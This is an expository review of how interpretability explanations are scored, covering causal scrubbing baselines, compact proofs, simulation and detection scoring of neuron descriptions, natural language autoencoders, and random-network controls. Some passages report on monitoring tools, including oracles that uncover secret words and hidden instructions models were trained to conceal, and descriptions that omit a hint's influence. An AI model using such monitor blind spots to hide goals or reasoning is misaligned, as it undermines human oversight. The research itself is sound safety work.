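The researchers also found, and rejected, another way to get from 77% to 84%. Instead of correcting the account of head 0.0, they split the input at each position into four pieces and drew each piece from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, so the test should have been harder to pass. But some positions carry stray signals that a string is unbalanced, and mixing pieces from several strings diluted those signals. The hypothesis also implies that drawing all four pieces from the same string should not lower the score, but doing so brings it back down to 77%. So a change that improved the explanation and one that only weakened the test produced the same score.

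### Worse than a constant guess

The final hypothesis, at 72%, leaves the model with a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573.$$

The scrubbed model therefore does worse than a program that never looks at the string. On Redwood's scale, the two come out as

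$$\frac{4.30 - 1.22}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 72\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4.30 - 0.573}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 87\%.$$

This happens because the shuffled baseline of 4.30 is a far higher loss than an uninformative prediction would get. The model is almost certain of every answer, and shuffling its answers among the strings makes 39% of them wrong. Each wrong answer has an average loss of about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. Most of the scale therefore measures the difference between confident wrong answers and uninformative ones, and a program can cover that part of the scale without using any information about parentheses.

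If the constant guess counts as 0% instead, the hypothesis that scored 93% drops to 48%, and the one that scored 72% drops to −113%. The experiments and losses are the same, so a score of 72% can't mean that the researchers understand 72% of the mechanism.

One author pointed out the comparison in a comment under the study, but argued that the explanation is still quite meaningful. Scrubbing leaves the model as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The author expected that adjusting the model's confidence to match its new error rate would give a much lower loss than the constant guess. The accuracy figures support this, since the scrubbed model is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%.

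In reply, Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the research, didn't object to such measurements but thought nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a rock's without very extensive justification. The author's point about confidence is a good argument that the scrubbed model keeps some real information about the string. But the adjustment was a prediction, not a result, and the author acknowledged in the same comment that the study probably should have included the comparison with a constant guess. Whenever a paper reports loss recovered, a reviewer can ask for this comparison, the raw losses and the accuracy.

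### The hypothesis that everything matters

A researcher can usually get a higher score by claiming less. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* lists this among the method's failings, since the test can't detect whether a hypothesis is specific enough. In the extreme case, the empty claim that every part matters always scores 100%.

Redwood's researchers experimented with a size penalty in an automated search for explanations. The penalty grew with the number of residual stream dimensions the model used under each explanation. They also required that an adversary couldn't change the scrubbed model's predictions much by adding parts the explanation left out.

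The size of the penalty can determine which explanation scores higher. Suppose one explanation names 10 of 100 dimensions and recovers 86%, while the trivial one names all 100 and recovers 100%. With a penalty of 0.1 points per named dimension, the trivial explanation wins, 90 to 85. With 0.5 points, it loses, 50 to 81. Nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty, so the researcher should at least fix it before seeing the scores.

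A small explanation can also be vague. "These ten dimensions matter somehow" is small, but it leaves out what the dimensions represent. The minimality test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* has the same limit. It checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections, and one published circuit, for completing the documentation of computer code, passed. Passing is evidence that the circuit has no unnecessary connections, but not that anyone has described its parts correctly.

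For now, reporting several versions of a claim together, as in the table for induction heads, is more informative than reporting a single score of 86%. The drop from version 3 to version 4 shows roughly how much the extra claims lower the score.

### How high the bar should be

A few months after *causal scrubbing* was published, one of its developers wrote in a comment on it that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. They thought explanations that scored 20% or 50% could plausibly be either good enough for making AI safe or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

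Buck Shlegeris later became more pessimistic, writing in a review on the same page that interpretability research won't produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models, and that he thought nobody had ever produced one. He considers the negative results the work's main contribution and wishes Redwood had never tried to find faithful explanations. Another commenter took him to mean explanations that people can fully understand. On that reading, researchers might still find the small set of parts that performs a task without being able to describe what each part does.

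In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe how they came to this view. Greenblatt had studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He chose this behaviour because it accounts for a fairly large part of such a model's loss, whereas he thinks researchers often pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He found many small rules, corrections to those rules, and corrections to the corrections, with no short way to write them down. He concludes that when an intervention confirms a mechanism, researchers tend to present it as the full explanation of a behaviour when it is only part of one.

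Greenblatt also recalls feeling "gaslit somewhat by the literature", which had led him to expect a deeper understanding, though he concedes that he and his colleagues may have read it carelessly. Most of his "is" and "was" research was never published, so outsiders can't check it.

These experiences are good evidence that faithful explanations are hard to find, and weaker evidence that nobody can find them. Another commenter on *causal scrubbing* applied their own version of the test to published explanations of models that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Explanations can therefore score well on the test, at least for toy models.

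A commenter writing a glossary of the field worried that causal scrubbing "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a circuit. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda argues that an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of a behaviour, or just the gist. His best example is an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it would otherwise copy. Restricting the head to roughly that role kept 77% of its benefit on ordinary text, but restricting it to a more specific mechanism for that role kept only 30–40%. He suspects that the ablations themselves cause some of the loss, for instance by upsetting a balance between two heads. Greenblatt sees no reason to blame the ablations ahead of the explanation.

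Greenblatt's own bar for explaining a whole large model is about 99%. He imagines a scale on which simple word statistics score 0% and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scores 100%. By his rough estimate, the weaker GPT-3.5 would score about 98%. An explanation of GPT-4 that scores 90% could therefore leave out everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, and he expects the dangerous abilities to be among those.

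Nanda found this compelling but replied that the stronger model probably gets a few crucial things right that the weaker model gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers can test explanations on those cases and don't need 99% on everything. A similar suggestion in the same dialogue is to add an explanation taken from a large model to a small one, and see whether it brings the small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the two differ greatly. The small model is then the baseline, so an explanation gets no credit for abilities that both models share.

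The disagreement is partly about what explanations are for. Nanda accepts that one ambitious plan, listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one, would need a bar of around 99.9%. That bar seems a long way off. Rohin Shah, commenting on the dialogue, says that researchers don't reach 99% even on single behaviours while keeping the explanation reasonably small. Nanda's team has since moved from full reverse engineering to practical tasks, as Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

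### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) grades an explanation by the proof it makes possible. Its verifier is a program that takes the model's weights and uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but is still true.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and uses explanations of how they work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Now suppose the model has one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A verifier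 using this explanation could check how strongly the head prefers the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, then assume the worst case for everything else.

The hypothesis that everything matters corresponds to running the model on every list, which gives the best possible guarantee but takes the longest calculation. The hypothesis that nothing matters needs almost no calculation and guarantees nothing. A useful explanation gets a good guarantee from a much shorter calculation than running every list. Someone still has to decide how much extra calculation a better guarantee justifies, but an explanation that gives a higher guaranteed minimum from a shorter calculation than another is better however that is decided.

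A partial pass is also easier to interpret. A proved minimum of 72% means the model answers at least 72% of the inputs correctly, whatever the baseline. Lucky cancellations can't raise this minimum, because the proof covers the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

That assumption is also the method's main weakness. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small errors, each of which moves the model's output up or down by 0.1. If the errors are independent and random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. Without information about their pattern, a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 10 and may leave no useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and see them as a key obstacle. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, though the result would no longer be a strict guarantee.

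The evidence so far comes from very simple models, with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Even for these, the researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. In their experiments, the guarantee got tighter as the explanation became more faithful, but writing the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the models. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues, and says the method can evaluate causal-mechanistic explanations from any source. A researcher could therefore use a verifier to check an explanation found with causal scrubbing, if the model is small enough.

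## Scoring descriptions in words by simulation

Causal scrubbing and compact proofs need a formal hypothesis, but most explanations of single neurons and features are short English phrases, such as "days of the week". Such a phrase is a claim about when the neuron or feature is active. In simulation scoring, researchers test this claim by giving a reader only the phrase and some new texts, then checking how well the reader predicts the activations. The reader is usually another language model, because scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand would take too long.

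### Explain, simulate, compare

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. For each neuron they took three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives some of the texts on which the neuron is most active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description.
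2. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives the description and some other texts without the activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Bills and colleagues regarded another test as the gold standard. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, ablation scoring replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

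$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is the average change in the output when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than the mean activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

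The researchers published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. Combinations of neurons optimised to be easy to describe averaged 0.718 in the same layer. Scores dropped sharply for larger models. Researchers later used the same kind of scoring for the features of sparse autoencoders.

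Even a perfect score does not establish the neuron's causal role. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the description "active on full stops" would be equally accurate either way.

### A neuron for "don't stop"

Leo Gao, one of the authors, found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first in the group to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", but GPT-4 describes it as firing on the word "stop". We test this description on 20 tokens, four of which are "stop", and two of those four follow "don't".

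| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 2 | 2 |
| Description predicts no firing | 0 | 16 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that happen, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Recall is the share of real firings that the description predicts, here 2 out of 2, or 1. If we count firing as 1 and not firing as 0, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{2 \times 16 - 2 \times 0}{\sqrt{4 \times 2 \times 18 \times 16}} = \frac{32}{48} \approx 0.67.$$

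The four numbers under the root are the totals of the table's rows and columns. If we remove the two cases of "stop" without "don't", precision and correlation are both 1 on the remaining 18 tokens. The description is as wrong as before, but no remaining token contradicts it.

A description can also be too narrow. If the neuron also fires on "stop" after "won't", the description "stop after don't" has perfect precision but misses some firings. The sample is more likely to reveal this mistake, because texts chosen for high activations will probably include "won't stop".

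### Why ten texts miss a broad description

Bills and colleagues typically scored a description on five texts with very high activations and five random ones. They included the high-activation texts because most neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample might contain no firings.

Only the five random texts are likely to contain a counterexample, and five are too few to find a rare one reliably. If a share $p$ of all texts contains "stop" without "don't", the chance that the five include at least one such text is $1-(1-p)^5$. If one text in a thousand is like this, the chance is about 0.5%, so "the word stop" will get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200 unless one of the top texts contains a counterexample. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample.

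Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked how often this happens with real neurons. They took neurons with known labels and either deleted half of the cases a label covered or added as many wrong cases as it already had. A sound score should drop after either change. After they added wrong cases, the correlation dropped for 99.9% of neurons when they sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the highest activations.

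So the problem is the sample, not correlation itself. Only five of the 18 scoring methods passed both tests: correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed because a description that predicts "never active" is right nearly all the time for a neuron that rarely activates.

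The texts that activate a neuron most also give a distorted picture of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) disabled the neurons of an image classifier one at a time. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect on the classifier's predictions. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but more weakly to dog-like animals, a response that its top images alone would not have revealed.

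Oikarinen and Weng also recommend using one model to write descriptions and another to simulate. If the same model does both, it can make the same mistake about a concept both times, and the description can still get a high score.

### Testing the best descriptions again

The most thorough check of the GPT-2 descriptions is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Huang, Geiger and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the method's best results.

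For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences. To test whether the neuron's description was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To test whether the description was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

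The average precision was 0.64, the recall 0.50 and the F1 score 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 score of 0, so the descriptions contained some information about their neurons. But the neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a mention of Wednesday and not on a mention of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, described as firing on words for small effects such as "negligible" and "minor", also fired on "drastic" and "major".

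Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of only 0.1 with the original score. Every original score was between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, a reviewer can't use the original score to pick the best descriptions from the top group. The precision figure depends on which words GPT-3.5 listed, so it doesn't estimate how often the description is wrong in ordinary text.

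Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affect behaviour as the descriptions suggest. If certain neurons represent years, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which make up 27% of all the descriptions. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out did no better than random ones. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen simply because their activations tracked the relevant tokens.

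That comparison shows that a set of neurons of this size could have passed, so the descriptions had picked out the wrong neurons. But Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem may be that single neurons are the wrong parts to describe.

### Detection and other ways to penalise breadth

One remedy is to treat a description as a yes/no classifier. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this suits sparse autoencoders, whose features are inactive on almost every text. In detection scoring, a model takes the description and a mixture of texts and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text.

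An earlier version by the research group EleutherAI used 50 texts where the feature was active, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts where it was inactive. This sample includes weak activations, which simulation on top texts tends to miss. EleutherAI estimated that the method would cost $125 for a million features with a small commercial model, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

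However, detection is hardly better at catching a description that is too broad. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive texts. If none of the 20 inactive texts contains "stop", then "the word stop" scores 100%. If ten of them contain "stop" without "don't", it scores 75%. But if only one text in a thousand contains "stop" without "don't", a random sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one. EleutherAI acknowledged this weakness, and balanced accuracy was one of the measures that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for breadth.

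The other methods differ mainly in where the counterexamples come from:

| Method | Task | Result for a broad description | Result for a narrow description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out the texts on which the feature is active | High, unless someone adds near misses | Low |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | High, because wrong highlights fall on random words | Low |
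| Neighbours | Tell the feature's texts from those of a similar feature | Low, if the similar feature covers the near misses | Low |
| Generation | Write texts that fit the description, then check whether the feature is active | Low | High |

Generation gives low scores to descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires on "stop" after "don't" but not on "stop" alone, a model asked for sentences with "stop" will write many that don't activate it. When EleutherAI tried generation, a significant fraction of descriptions failed to produce sentences that activated their features, though the writing model may have been partly responsible. Generation can miss descriptions that are too narrow, because "stop after don't" would pass even if the neuron also fires after "won't". A reviewer should therefore ask for one score that drops when a description is too broad and another that drops when it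 is too narrow.

Writing the near misses by hand is even better. Anyone who claims that a neuron responds to "stop" can take a minute to list "bus stop", "please stop" and "won't stop" before running the model. These phrases test the claim more severely than thousands of random texts.

None of these methods helps with a feature whose main role is to affect the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. They switch the feature on while the model writes, and measure how much more probability a scorer assigns to the description when given the altered text instead of normal text. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition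 is easy to describe.

### Vague words and formal languages

A better sample doesn't help if it's unclear what the description covers. More than 30% of the descriptions produced by Bills and colleagues' method contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. A defender can cite "sentence-ending punctuation" if the neuron fires on a question mark and "specifically periods" if it doesn't, so neither result counts against the description.

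A description's precision and recall are undefined until someone decides which words it covers. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so vagueness didn't lower the precision of 0.64 or the recall of 0.50.

Readers of a stored list of machine-written phrases can't ask what an unclear phrase means, as they could in conversation. We could restrict descriptions to a less ambiguous kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand them. Huang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language, whose expressions already have exact meanings.

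Ordinary language also has advantages. Anyone can read it, and it is flexible enough to cover a very wide range of subjects with a modest vocabulary. Huang and colleagues accept both points, and think the GPT-4 descriptions can be useful for exploring hypotheses. Some features may also track things with no sharp boundary, such as a sarcastic tone, and an exact formula would probably misdescribe those by imposing one.

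As a compromise, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) builds descriptions from exact strings, words in all their forms, categories of words, and contexts. The "don't stop" neuron would be `[:symbol don't:][:symbol stop:]`, which clearly excludes "bus stop". A category such as `[:field color:]` still needs a judge to decide whether "silver" counts, but the reader can see which part of the description is open to judgement.

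The structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that used ordinary English. Boggust and colleagues report that the structured descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones. Their statistics support this for generation scores in all three sets of features they studied, but for detection in only one. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the descriptions, which Oikarinen and Weng warn against.

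### Models that describe activations in free text

Since 2025, the most prominent new systems have moved towards longer and freer descriptions. They describe the whole activation vector at one point in a text rather than when a single neuron fires. Simulation scoring doesn't fit these descriptions well, so researchers have had to find other tests.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested these oracles on models with known secrets. In one task, 20 versions of a model had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another task, the oracle identified the hidden instructions a model was following in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The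 oracles also identified changes caused by fine-tuning, such as a tendency to give risky financial advice.

This kind of test is good because the right answer is fixed in advance and a vague answer gets no credit. But an oracle that is wrong about secret words 79% of the time can only suggest a hypothesis, not confirm it. The question can also give the oracle a hint, since asking for the secret word implies that there is one.

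Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by starting from Claude-written summaries and penalising the first model for drifting from that style.

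They tested the descriptions in several other ways:

- On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.
- Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the rebuilding, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.
- When a separate model compared individual claims with the text that Claude had been reading, many were false. Broad claims about the theme were true more often than specific ones. With a passage on Korean history, for instance, the description might get the dynasty right and cite a source that the passage never mentions.
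- In a description of Claude planning a rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They rebuilt the vector from both versions and pushed Claude's activations along the difference. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended.

Claims about themes are the most reliable but also rule out the least, which is a problem for anyone who wants falsifiable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to confirm anything important by another method. They did this themselves when the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was answering English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. They later found faulty training data that would explain this.

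Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurately rebuilding a vector from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the vector. They are also cautious about the other tests. Descriptions stating that Claude believed it was being tested became rarer when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is consistent with Claude having that belief, but it would also happen if the activations only tracked how artificial the prompt looked.

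Rebuilding a vector accurately doesn't show that its description is true. Suppose the first model writes "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the second model swaps them back before rebuilding the vector. The rebuilt vectors are as good as before, but the descriptions mislead every human reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no score based on rebuilding can guarantee that readers will get the right meaning.

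Denamganaï therefore tested whether readers could use the descriptions to pick out a true account of a conversation, using two open models and just under 100 conversations for each. For every conversation, a language model wrote one true account and several fluent false ones that changed one or two details. On the scoring scale, 0% is the result for readers given a description of the wrong conversation, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for one open model and about 25% for the other. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. Descriptions from an activation oracle did little better, at 19%, but Denamganaï asked the oracle only one general question, and oracles are built to answer specific ones.

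Readers did much better at matching a description to the right conversation, scoring 58% to 74% for the first model. The descriptions were therefore good enough to identify the subject but, like "the word stop", too imprecise to rule out a close rival.

A reviewer who has the conversation doesn't need a description of it, so Denamganaï also asked a question that the conversation can't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect the hint's influence, so the activations contained that information. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence. If a safety claim relies on such a description not mentioning something, a reviewer should first ask for cases where that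 thing was certainly present and check how often the descriptions mentioned it.

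## Checking that a false explanation would score badly

In 2009 psychologists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A common analysis found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran the experiment in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* to expose a statistical mistake. A typical scan measures about 130,000 points, and the software tests each one for activity. At their threshold, about one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, so about 130 points will look active by chance. Once they corrected for the number of tests, no active points remained, even at much looser thresholds. The original cluster was obviously an error because the salmon was dead,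 but in a living volunteer it might have passed for a discovery.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. A "dead salmon" here is an explanation that a method produces for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper lists examples from saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. Researchers who have run a method only on the network they want to explain can't tell whether it would also produce an explanation when there is no mechanism to find. They also need controls, which are cases where they already know the explanation is false or empty.

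### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers infer an explanation from a network's behaviour on a limited number of inputs and interventions, much as a pollster infers public opinion from a sample. They should therefore report a margin of error and test the explanation against a stated alternative. They should also state which questions about the network the explanation is supposed to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors.

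The usual alternative is that the method would have done as well on a network without the mechanism. Such null networks are cheap to build. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only some layers, rotate the activations at random, or take a half-trained copy of the model. They then run the same method on $B$ null networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

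With 20 null networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If three of the 20 score at least as high as the real network, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is weak evidence for the explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies.

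Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it wouldn't help here. Probes on random networks really do beat guessing, so guessing is too weak a comparison. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random copies grew in later layers, and a more sensitive test might have confirmed that lead.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

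Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check of this kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on four altered versions of each:

| Version | What is random | What the network still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Every weight, redrawn with the mean and variance of the original weight matrix | A fixed but meaningless vector for each token |
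| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Everything except the token embeddings and the output matrix | The trained vector for each token |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as it was before training began | A fixed but meaningless vector for each token |
| Noise control | The token vectors, redrawn every time a token occurs | Nothing that identifies the token |

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a Llama model with 70 billion weights describe them. The same model then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, judging whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times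 as much text gave much the same results.

The scores did differ in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively badly. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and random networks. So the scores may be more informative for small models than for large ones.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, but in the randomised ones most features remained active on only one or a few tokens. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers or a vehicle's documents. Such a feature is easy to describe and gets a high score. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions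 well.

The paper recommends treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient, routinely comparing them with scores from randomised networks, and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. It doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model as it was, but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

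These figures make the random versions look better than they were. The closest matches came from a version whose feature directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and the autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%. The study's test on artificial data is more worrying. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features.

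### Structure that random networks inherit from the data

Unlike the dead salmon, a random network still carries information about its input. Language itself has structure, since most words are rare and each tends to occur with certain others. In three of the four altered networks, every occurrence of "papers" enters as the same vector, and the random layers transform this vector without erasing it. "Active on the word 'papers'" is therefore a true description of a feature in a random network, and its high score is correct.

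In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input. Random layers also made unstructured noise look sparser, so some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

This objection is correct, but it only changes what the control tests. A high score on a random network doesn't refute the description, but it does show that a high score isn't enough to conclude that the model learned the feature or computes it in its layers. The evidence for that conclusion is how much better the trained network scores than the random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures this difference with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The token embeddings alone accounted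 for about 45% of the variation in location, and after random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Much of the location information was therefore already in the embeddings before any layer had run.

To test a claim that part of a network performs a computation, a researcher has to randomise that part. Suppose someone claims that a model's layers work out whether a user intends harm, and cites as evidence a probe that identifies harmful requests. The right control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers. If a probe on this network does just as well, the original probe may only be picking up alarming words. Because the embeddings were also trained, this control isolates what the layers add, not everything the model learned.

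### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

A test can also reveal its own answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their descriptions. A typical test has 20 texts where the feature is active and five where it isn't. In the active texts, the software highlights the tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In the inactive ones, it highlights a fixed number of random tokens, based on how many tokens are active at all in the active texts. That number is usually larger than the number of tokens that reach 30%, so inactive texts had 3.6 highlights on average and active texts had 1.9.

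In one test, every active text had one highlight and every inactive text had two, so anyone could classify all 25 correctly by counting highlights. Over 1,001 tests of GPT-2 features, a rule that only counts highlights reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, while language models that had read the descriptions reached 83.8%. The rule required knowing in advance how many highlights the inactive texts had. A version without this information still outperformed the language models on 500 new features, by 90.2% to 84.4%, though its advantage was unclear on a small set of tests from a Gemma model.

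Chen found similar clues in other data. Neuronpedia's short excerpts are usually centred on the strongest activation, so predicting a peak at the ninth of 17 tokens gives a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, the five texts with the highest activations come first in each file. Predicting activity only on those five gives 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions averaged 0.160.

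The presence of these clues doesn't show that the language models used them. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files. When Chen removed the clue from the highlights, the accuracy of one of Neuronpedia's scorers, a Llama model, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The other, a Gemini model, may have relied partly on position, since it was 24 points less likely to accept an active text if the central token wasn't highlighted. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong, but the test for this was weak and, in all 200 trials, missed a clue that Chen had planted.

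A more direct control is to give the scorer the description of a different feature. On texts cut at random positions, activations predicted by a commercial model called Jev correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. For a small open Llama model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models must have used the descriptions. Chen counts a score as evidence for a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description, and scores from shuffled descriptions don't meet that standard.

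Chen recommends four checks for benchmarks:

1. Report the best rule that ignores the description next to every score.
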